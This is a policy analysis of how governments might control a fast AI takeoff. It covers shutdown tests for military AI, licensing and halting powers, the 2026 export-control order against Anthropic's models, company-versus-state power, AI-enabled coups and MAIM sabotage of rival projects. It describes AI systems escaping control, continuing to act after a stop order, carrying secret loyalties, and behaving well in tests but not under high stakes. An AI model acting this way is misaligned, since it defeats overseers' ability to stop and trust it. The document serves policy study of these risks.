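Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a more demanding test, in which defense programs would have to show, under realistic pressure, that they could withdraw an AI's authority everywhere it had spread, confirm this with independent records and continue essential work without the AI. The article gives the example of an officer who tells a logistics system to stop redirecting shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent keeps making changes through a separate service. The proposed test is much better than testing a switch on a control panel, since it checks whether the AI has actually stopped.

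Torges looks to nuclear command for other safeguards, because nuclear states have long had to protect overwhelming force from mistakes by a few people. Armed forces can use cryptography to verify that orders are genuine. They can limit how much of the force any one command post can reach, and avoid giving every post the same weakness. They can require more than one person to approve a major attack. Commanders will probably accept measures that protect their own control, but Torges expects them to resist a rule that lets others block their orders.

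Having eight suppliers may help the Pentagon with shared weaknesses. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But the Pentagon won't have eight independent systems if most officers use the same model, or if the models all learned similar habits in training.

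Spreading control of military drones among many units would make it harder for an AI to capture the whole force. Hegseth has announced a combatant command for autonomous warfare, according to RealClearDefense's *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'*. In Common Dreams' *Killer Robots*, critics object that centralized control would make the weapons less useful to commanders in the field, though their concern is winning ordinary wars rather than containing an AI.

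ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require proof that an AI system is reliable and open to oversight before the Pentagon signs a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once the system is in the field. It also recommends allowing fully autonomous attacks only as exceptions, justified mission by mission. A more modest bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting and create voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

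Steckler would probably welcome most of this. He thinks poorly controlled military AI is dangerous even if it never comes close to a takeover, and that many fixes for today's failures would also reduce the more extreme risks. A brigade that spent one week a year without AI would be better prepared for a rogue AI and for an enemy that jammed its networks. The exercise would be slow and frustrating, but commanders would learn which officers could still plan an attack with a map and a radio.

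## What states could do through the companies that build AI

Until an AI escapes, it belongs to a company that a government can give orders to, and courts can enforce those orders by fining the company or jailing its chief executive. A rogue AI would ignore such orders, and force is a weak last resort once people have lost control. A state therefore has most of its influence earlier, while the AI is still in the company's data centers and the staff can switch it off.

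A state could require reports and send inspectors, license new models, slow or stop their development, work with the companies as partners, or run the project itself. In 2026 the United States tried parts of several of these approaches, mostly without new laws.

### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It announced the shutdown the same day, although it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

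The letter didn't specify the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had already asked the company to pause the release, without success. The Commerce Department then used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

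The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026).

This is the best evidence so far that a government can act quickly against an AI company. News of the Medicare breach took three months to reach Australia's prime minister, but once American officials had a legal tool and a company that obeyed, they needed only hours to act. But the order was aimed at users. By Anthropic's account, American employees could have kept using both models, including to build their successors. The median speed-up in Forethought's simulation is eight times the recent pace of software progress. At that rate, almost five months of ordinary progress could have taken place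 during the 18-day suspension.

The order also gave later government requests more weight. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice, although Trump's June 2 executive order had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

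### Reports and inspectors

The mildest form of control is to require companies to tell the government what is happening. If a six-month takeoff began inside one company, reports could alert officials to it, but officials would need some other power to do anything about it.

The deadlines in current proposals suit ordinary regulation better than a takeoff. A Senate bill that Vincent describes would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. A House draft from June would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The table converts each delay into the time the same software progress would take at the old pace, assuming an eightfold speedup.

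| Duty | Delay | Equivalent progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Report stolen model weights (Senate bill) | 72 hours | 24 days |
| Report worrying behavior (Senate bill) | 7 days | 8 weeks |
| Report a critical safety incident (House draft) | 15 days | 4 months |
| The same, if lives are at imminent risk (House draft) | 24 hours | 8 days |
| Outside audit (House draft) | Every six months | 4 years |

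The shorter deadlines would be quick enough for a break-in. But a takeoff might not count as an incident, because the company might break no rule and harm nobody while its models improved. Audits could miss it too, since the only one in a half-year might take place in the first week of January, before the takeoff began.

Inspectors who work inside the company could follow warning signs that outsiders can't see. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's Amodei has proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

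The government would have to recruit inspectors before the takeoff. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, as Hatheway notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). The government wouldn't need many inspectors, though. There are only about five frontier developers, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Twenty inspectors at each company would make a hundred, fewer than many agencies employ to inspect food. They would be expensive, and some would have to inspect their former colleagues.

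### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it offers a new model to the public. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this. Under the milder June executive order, developers voluntarily submit models for a 30-day review. The order also tells the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes this test as groundwork for a mandatory system, since licensing does little good unless someone can measure when a model has become dangerous.

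Licensing has a serious gap in a fast takeoff, because the company doesn't have to release anything. In the January example, it could keep its improving models to itself for six months and apply for its first license in July, when it already has a superintelligence.

Other governments' rules have similar gaps. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. But its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but the rules don't apply to organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China.

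Beijing has less need for a precise rule. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling shares worth about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. A government with that much discretion over companies could probably halt an AI project in a day. Europe has clearer legal powers, but most of the leading developers keep their staff and computers elsewhere. The European Commission could stop a model from being sold or used in Europe, but the takeoff could continue in California.

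The SAFE AI Act would narrow the gap by having evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of the three main bills before Congress (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The third is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on private assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

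Any license also needs a legal basis that can survive a lawsuit. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system unless an existing or new law supported it. If judges decided that a model's output was protected speech, the government would probably also need clear standards, prompt decisions and a way for companies to appeal. The export-control order had little of this. Transformer called it arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and the administration's feud with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, under a fair process set out in law.

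Testing models before release also depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An agency that needed two months to evaluate each model would soon fall far behind a company that produced a new one every month.

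### Slowing or halting development

The most direct way to affect a takeoff is to control its pace. In November Amodei suggested possibly waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help develop its successor. Suppose the January takeoff consists of six models, each working for a month before the next takes over. Waiting that long at each of the five handovers would add 300 to 450 days, so the takeoff would last 16 to 21 months instead of six.

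That would be long enough for several rounds of testing and for most of the slow responses described earlier. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working during each wait. A company might also improve one model continuously and argue that it never had a new one, so the rule would have to define a successor by what it can do, or limit the compute for AI research.

The SAFE AI Act would take the second approach further by letting CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Inspectors would still have to check that chips reserved for customers were not running experiments at night.

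Although a complete halt is simpler to describe, it is harder to order. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the January takeoff, the risk might not look imminent until May, when a month's delay would matter far more than in February. To act in February, the secretary would have to stop a profitable company with only a graph as evidence.

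Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to avoid this judgment by permanently banning the development and deployment of superintelligence. A ban would give companies notice before they built anything, but someone would still have to decide which training runs violated it. Amodei opposes halting development entirely, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first. That objection is weaker if governments can verify one another's limits, which would require an international agreement.

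Congress was still far from passing any of this in December. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their House draft on June 4. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". The time from that draft to December was as long as the whole takeoff in the example.

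The November elections improved the bills' chances. From January, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need there. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override him.

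Timing would be a problem even after a bill passed. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in February 2027, those measures would start in August 2028. If a takeoff began before then, as the AI Futures forecasts suggest it could, the government might have the power to stop a company but no inspectors to judge when to use that power.

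### Partnership and its limits

A government can also get substantial commitments from companies by asking. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes independent safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

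The Super Intelligence Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). During a takeoff, this direct line could get an urgent warning to the president within an afternoon. But the Force's announced job is to coordinate the government's work and its dealings with companies and the public. If a developer refused to stop, the Force would have to rely on another agency's powers to make it.

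If a company is willing, partnership could work better than regulation. Engineers could call officials on the day their agents began to do most of the research. Government security specialists could help protect the weights from foreign spies, and cleared staff could test the model on classified problems. Partnership requires contracts, security clearances and a secure place to work, which take months to arrange. It also depends on the company continuing to cooperate as its model becomes more valuable.

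The government acted quickly in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but neither the supply chain label nor the deals with eight other firms forced the company to drop its limits on using Claude for surveillance and warfare. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation, according to MeriTalk, and in October Vincent described the relationship as sharply fractured.

Those tools were for getting rid of a supplier. In a takeoff, the government might instead need close access to the company with the best model. If Anthropic had that model, officials would have to ask for help from a company that was suing the government.

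### A state-run project

A government that trusts neither regulation nor partnership could take over AI development. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar program to build AI that matches or surpasses humans at all intellectual work.

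A state would take too long to build its own AI project from nothing. The Manhattan Project took almost three years from August 1942, when the army created its administration, to the first bomb test in July 1945. A state would more realistically take over a company that already had the chips and the researchers. Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 shows that a government can take formal control quickly, but also that little may change at first, since the companies' own executives continued to run the mills for the government.

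In the January takeoff, officials might take control of the company in March but still depend on its engineers. Some of the best might be foreigners without security clearances, and others might resign. The government would also need a law that allowed the takeover, money to compensate the owners, secure data centers, and a decision about who could give the AI orders. If it waited until March to arrange all this, the takeoff could be over before it was ready.

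A single project would have some advantages. Its managers could spend an extra month on safety tests without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and soldiers could guard the weights. But the commission wanted its program to race to the technology, and a project with that aim might also skip the extra month of tests. Secrecy would also remove some of the outsiders who catch mistakes. In July, Hugging Face was able to publish what had happened to it and METR was able to send investigators to OpenAI, but officials in a classified program might treat both as security breaches.

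### Whether a company could outgrow the state

All these options assume that the state remains the stronger party. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that a fast takeoff could reverse this. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars.
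2. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so customers can choose between similar products.
3. When AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months becomes a much larger gap in capability.
4. The leader's AI may then be so far ahead that neither governments nor other companies' models can defend against it.
5. The police and the armed forces would have to rely on that one company for protection, including protection from its own AI.

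A small lead can become a large gap if the leader's research speeds up first. Suppose two companies are three months apart and software normally doubles in quality every three months. The leader's software is then twice as good. If the leader's research becomes eight times as fast and its rival's doesn't for another three months, the leader makes two years of progress in that time, or eight doublings, while the rival's software doubles once. The leader's software is then about 250 times as good as the rival's.

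With only a twofold speed-up, the low end of Forethought's range, the gap would be fourfold. Both figures are probably too high, because the rival would already be using its own, slightly weaker AI for research. Rivals could also hire the leader's staff, copy its published products or steal its model weights. If the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough, the leader would slow down and the others would catch up. Cotra accepts that much depends on the speed of takeoff.

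She also considers a company that keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. This part of her case is less convincing, because the company would need factories, which a government could see and seize. A company would not need factories to gain power over a government that depended on its AI. For example, if a foreign state's AI were finding hundreds of new flaws in American power stations every day, only one company's model might be able to repair them fast enough. The president could still legally send troops to the company's headquarters, but its chief executive could reasonably warn that this might stop the repairs.

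Keeping several companies evenly matched would help, but Cotra notes that this is hard to arrange and leaves each company less time for safety. She is more interested in two rules. One would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise.

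The rule on access would let governments and rivals defend themselves with the same tools as the leader. It would also put dangerous abilities on sale, which the American government was trying to prevent in June. A compromise would be to give each new model first to government agencies and a few competing developers, but Sam Altman has already objected to the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Access would also help less if the company kept 90 percent of its chips, because it could then run nine copies of the model for every one that everyone else combined could rent.

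Training AI to obey the law protects better against a rogue chief executive than against a bad government, which can change the law. Obedience would also be hard to check, because a model might follow the law in every test and still favor the company when the stakes were high. Cotra says both rules would need a third party to verify compliance. That party would need access to the training process, and so would need the same scarce experts as the inspectors.

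Another way to limit companies' power is to bar them from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure those systems run on. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed this split, which would force Amazon, for example, to give up one or the other, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). A developer that rented all its chips could not finish a takeoff if the chips' owner switched them off. But the developer could still make the owner dependent on its AI, and the split would take years of lawsuits and sales.

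### When the state is the danger

A government strong enough to control such a company could become dangerous itself. It would already have police, prisons and an army, and its leaders might use a superintelligence to stay in power.

As armed forces automate, a coup needs fewer soldiers who are willing to join it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three ways in which someone could gain enough control of military AI to seize a country:

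- Officials could openly train it to obey a head of state instead of the law.
- A developer or a foreign power could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the right moment and perhaps passed the loyalty on to the models it helped train.
- A group with much better AI could hack into the armed forces' systems and use or disable them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* likewise warns about AI that is openly loyal to particular people, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the best models. A state-run project would make the first and third dangers worse, because its chain of command would end with one politician and it would put the best AI in few hands.

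Political control wouldn't necessarily keep the company in check either. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government responds to an intelligence explosion in 2029 by merging all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 its executives steer most major decisions without staging a coup, despite holding a minority of seats, because the advice that reaches everyone else passes through systems they control.

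There are reasons to think this won't happen. Coups in mature democracies are extremely rare, and 80,000 Hours accepts that power could stay spread out if the intelligence explosion fizzled or competition stayed strong. Most powerful people would lose from someone else's takeover, so they have a motive to prevent it. But they would need to understand what was happening in time to act, and a six-month takeoff could start and finish between two elections.

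Some of the worries don't require superintelligence. The administration finalized its framework for reviewing frontier models in August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules a president could give the newest model to his own party's campaign and withhold it from the other party's, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It doesn't allege that either has happened. It thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

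### Checks that would still allow a quick decision

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These checks take time, which is scarce in a takeoff. If a judge had to approve every halt beforehand and took two weeks, the company's software might double in quality before the ruling.

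Most of that conflict disappears if a court reviews a halt after it takes effect. The halt could begin within the hour and expire after ten days unless the court extended it. A mistaken or corrupt order would then delay the company by ten days. Orders that release a dangerous model, or give one official exclusive use of it, are hard to reverse, so review should come first. A law could require several people from different institutions to approve them.

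Developers and governments could also train military models to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the president, and keep records that no single office could alter. Independent teams could search new models for secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours considers such audits and stronger security inside AI companies among the more tractable measures. However, it warns that people in authority might remove a safeguard once it became inconvenient.

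The inspectors would be harder to remove if they had more than one superior. An inspector who answers only to the White House is useful against a reckless company but offers little protection against a president who asks the company for a personally loyal model. If the inspector also had to report every month to members of both parties in Congress, the president would have to keep those members quiet as well.

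## Threatening or striking another state's AI project

A government can't use any of these powers on a company in another country. If a takeoff began in California, the Chinese government could not license the company's models, inspect its data centers or order it to stop. The US government would have the same problem if the company were in Hangzhou. Either government would have reason to worry about a takeoff in the other's country, because the AI might escape and harm people everywhere, or stay under control and give the other state a decisive strategic advantage.

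States have used force over similar fears. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. This was a preventive strike, which is an attack on a threat that is still developing. A preemptive strike is an attack on an enemy who is about to attack. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably, partly because nobody knows how close the threat is.

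### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most discussed plan for this situation dates from March 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. Their argument goes like this:

1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
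2. Its rivals would rather risk a confrontation than accept either outcome.
3. Rivals can sabotage a large AI project fairly easily.
4. Every state therefore expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control, so no state makes one.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side attacked because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to wreck another state's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

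The plan has a ladder of increasingly severe measures.

| Step | What the attacking state does |
|---|---|
| Spying | Finds out what the rival's project is doing and where |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders to tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers to make a training run quietly go wrong |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant |
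| Physical attack | Strikes the data centers |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. A state that starts with the mildest measures can show growing alarm and give its rival several chances to stop before anyone fires a missile. They also want states to build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to discuss beforehand which projects they would find intolerable.

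A state could try to protect its data centers from a strike by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build (six to ten years instead of two, for example) and that the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the site, and a rival would have years to object while it was being built.

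### Whether a rival's progress is visible

A state can't sabotage a takeoff it doesn't know about. Satellites can photograph a data center but can't show what its chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms and training data can matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong reasoning model that cost much less than its American competitors.

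Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, or might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. A software intelligence explosion makes the second mistake more likely, because it needs no new buildings.

The alternative is to have spies inside the project, which is probably easier for China. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report, circulated in the Trump White House, that found weaknesses at all the new American AI data centers. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate because the state watches its own people more closely. Beijing might therefore know a good deal about an American takeoff, while Washington had to guess about a Chinese one.

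Even good spies might misunderstand what they saw. In 2026, OpenAI's staff watched their AI agents break the rules for weeks without realizing how serious it was. A foreign spy with a few stolen documents would have less information than they did.

Spies who can see a model's progress may also be able to steal the model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give this as a reason to doubt that any state would get far ahead. A defender of the MAIM paper replied below their essay that theft is arguably a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would restore the balance between them, but it would also make loss of control more likely, because both states would then be running the dangerous model and it could escape from either.

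### Where to draw the line

Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step looks worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If an American company automates slightly more of its research each month, Chinese leaders have to decide when to object.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. This line is sensible because the feedback loop would start there, but it is easy to blur. If AI did 95 percent of a company's research tasks and a few employees still approved every experiment, the company could truthfully say that people were involved, even though its research might be going nearly as fast as with full automation.

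Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts also enforce vague words such as "reasonable". But everyone would notice a national blackout the day it happened, whereas two governments could honestly disagree for months about whether a recursion had begun.

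If talking fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to use mild sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a developer that expects sabotage has less reason to race, whoever carries it out. But sabotage works poorly as a warning if the rival can't tell who did it. An engineer who finds corrupted training data might blame a bug, a criminal or the AI itself. Even if she suspected a foreign government, she wouldn't know which one had objected, or to what. An attacker that wants to send a message has to admit what it did, at least privately, and risk retaliation.

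Another objection, from David Abecassis of MIRI, is that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, which agrees with the models described earlier. If it proved faster, they propose using the same inspections to enforce a limit that would be reached earlier, such as a cap on the amount of research done by AI.

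### How much time sabotage would buy

Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would achieve as much. The victim could rebuild its data centers or move training to sites the attacker had missed, and bombing wouldn't erase its researchers' knowledge.

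As a rough guide, Davidson and Houlden's equations imply that a developer left with a tenth of its chips would improve its software at about a quarter of its former pace. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's AI chips halfway through a six-month takeoff, the remaining three months of progress would take about 12 months, a delay of nine months.

The government could shorten that delay by giving the developer everyone else's surviving chips. If the attack destroyed nine-tenths of the country's AI chips and the developer had owned a fifth of them, this would leave it with half as many as it started with. Its AI would improve at about two-thirds of the former pace, and the project would finish only six or seven weeks late. Moving the work to scattered sites would take time, and some sites might lack the right equipment. Still, the attacker might gain less than two months after risking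 a war.

If the same attack came on the first day, the takeoff would last 24 months instead of six, as long as the developer got no replacement chips. But on the first day there would be very little evidence to justify an attack.

Covert sabotage is cheaper and might work for a while. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for months before Iran understood why they kept failing. But once the victim finds the flaw, it can fix the problem and check for others. Physical attacks can also strengthen a government's determination. After Israel's strike on Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council also unanimously condemned the strike, so an attacker could not count on other states' approval.

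### Whether a nuclear power would believe the threat

A threat deters only if the other side expects the state to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American data centers would have to take that possibility seriously, and they might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

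Mazarr raises a more practical doubt about the threat in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds, since at most a few dozen American sites can train a frontier model. But the calculation above suggests that destroying nearly all of those might still not be enough.

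History gives some support to both sides. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet officials asked how other governments would react to an attack on China's small nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack. But in June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, deep inside Russia, without causing a nuclear war. A nuclear state will evidently tolerate some attacks on its territory. However, Ukraine was already at war with Russia and had less to lose by escalating than China or the United States would.

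Threats from the lower half of the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, are more credible than those from the upper half. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers, because that is already their job. But attacks from the lower half would probably delay the rival's project less.

Even a credible threat may not change what the rival does. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in an earlier RAND commentary that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a threatened state may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help. A determined rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refused to negotiate while fortifying its data centers, others would know what it intended. This is a fair defense of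 sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it gives less support to the claim that nobody would try for sole control.

### How a shorter takeoff rewards striking early

A simple example shows how the speed of takeoff affects these decisions. State A has begun to automate its AI research. State B's spies need two months to find out and convince their leaders, and sabotage then takes another month. B has to finish the sabotage before A's takeoff is two-thirds over, because by then A's AI can protect its own data centers.

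In a two-year takeoff, the deadline comes after 16 months, so B has 13 months left for talks and warnings. In a six-month takeoff, it has one month. In a three-month takeoff, the deadline comes after two months, when B's leaders have only just understood the reports. If B expects a takeoff that fast, it has to start sabotage before it knows A's takeoff has begun.

B's leaders also have to decide how sure they need to be that the threat is real before they attack. Suppose they put the harm from being dominated at 100 and the harm from the crisis after an attack at 40. Attacking now loses them 40 whether or not the threat is real. Waiting loses them nothing if the threat is a false alarm, 40 if it is real and they can still stop A later, and 100 if it is real and they can't.

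| Length of A's takeoff | Time left for talks | Assumed chance of stopping A after waiting | How sure B must be before attacking now looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 13 months | 90% | 87% |
| Six months | 1 month | 50% | 57% |
| Three months | None | 0% | 40% |

In the six-month case, for example, B loses an average of 70 by waiting if the threat is real, and 40 ÷ 70 is about 57 percent. With the shortest takeoff, B should attack even if it thinks the alarm is probably false.

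This result assumes that an attack would do much less harm than domination. If B expected an attack to cause nuclear war and considered that at least as bad as domination, it should never attack, however short the takeoff. The danger is greatest when leaders wrongly think they can control a crisis.

A can do the same calculation. If A knows that B might attack on a 40 percent suspicion, it has a reason to hide its research, which makes B more suspicious, and perhaps to disable B's hackers and missiles first. Arnold describes how each side could conclude that it has to attack because the other is about to, and the earlier RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

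Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states toward war anyway, and that MAIM at least adds steps, conversations and inspections. The example partly supports them. If inspectors cut the time B needed to notice a takeoff from two months to one week, B would have about three weeks for talks even in the three-month case. But A would have to admit the inspectors before the crisis, and a state that plans to get ahead has a strong reason to refuse.

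Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the race as a game between the United States and China. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still by betraying the other. Invented scores show how this works, with the American result first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
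|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 point each, instead of the 3 each they would get if neither did. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in his version too, and that adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

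His last version is more hopeful because it adds dangers that both states share, such as losing control of the AI. In the table, this could mean subtracting 2 from every score except when both sides hold back. A state that expected the other to hold back would then get 3 by doing the same and only 2 by sabotaging. But a state that expected sabotage would still do better by sabotaging too. Fear of a rogue AI can therefore make cooperation worthwhile, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

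### Plans in Washington

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a long study by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The study assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, exists or soon will. It then follows the choices facing Washington and Beijing through four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it.

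It recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building such AI, though the summary doesn't recommend bombing. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about it.

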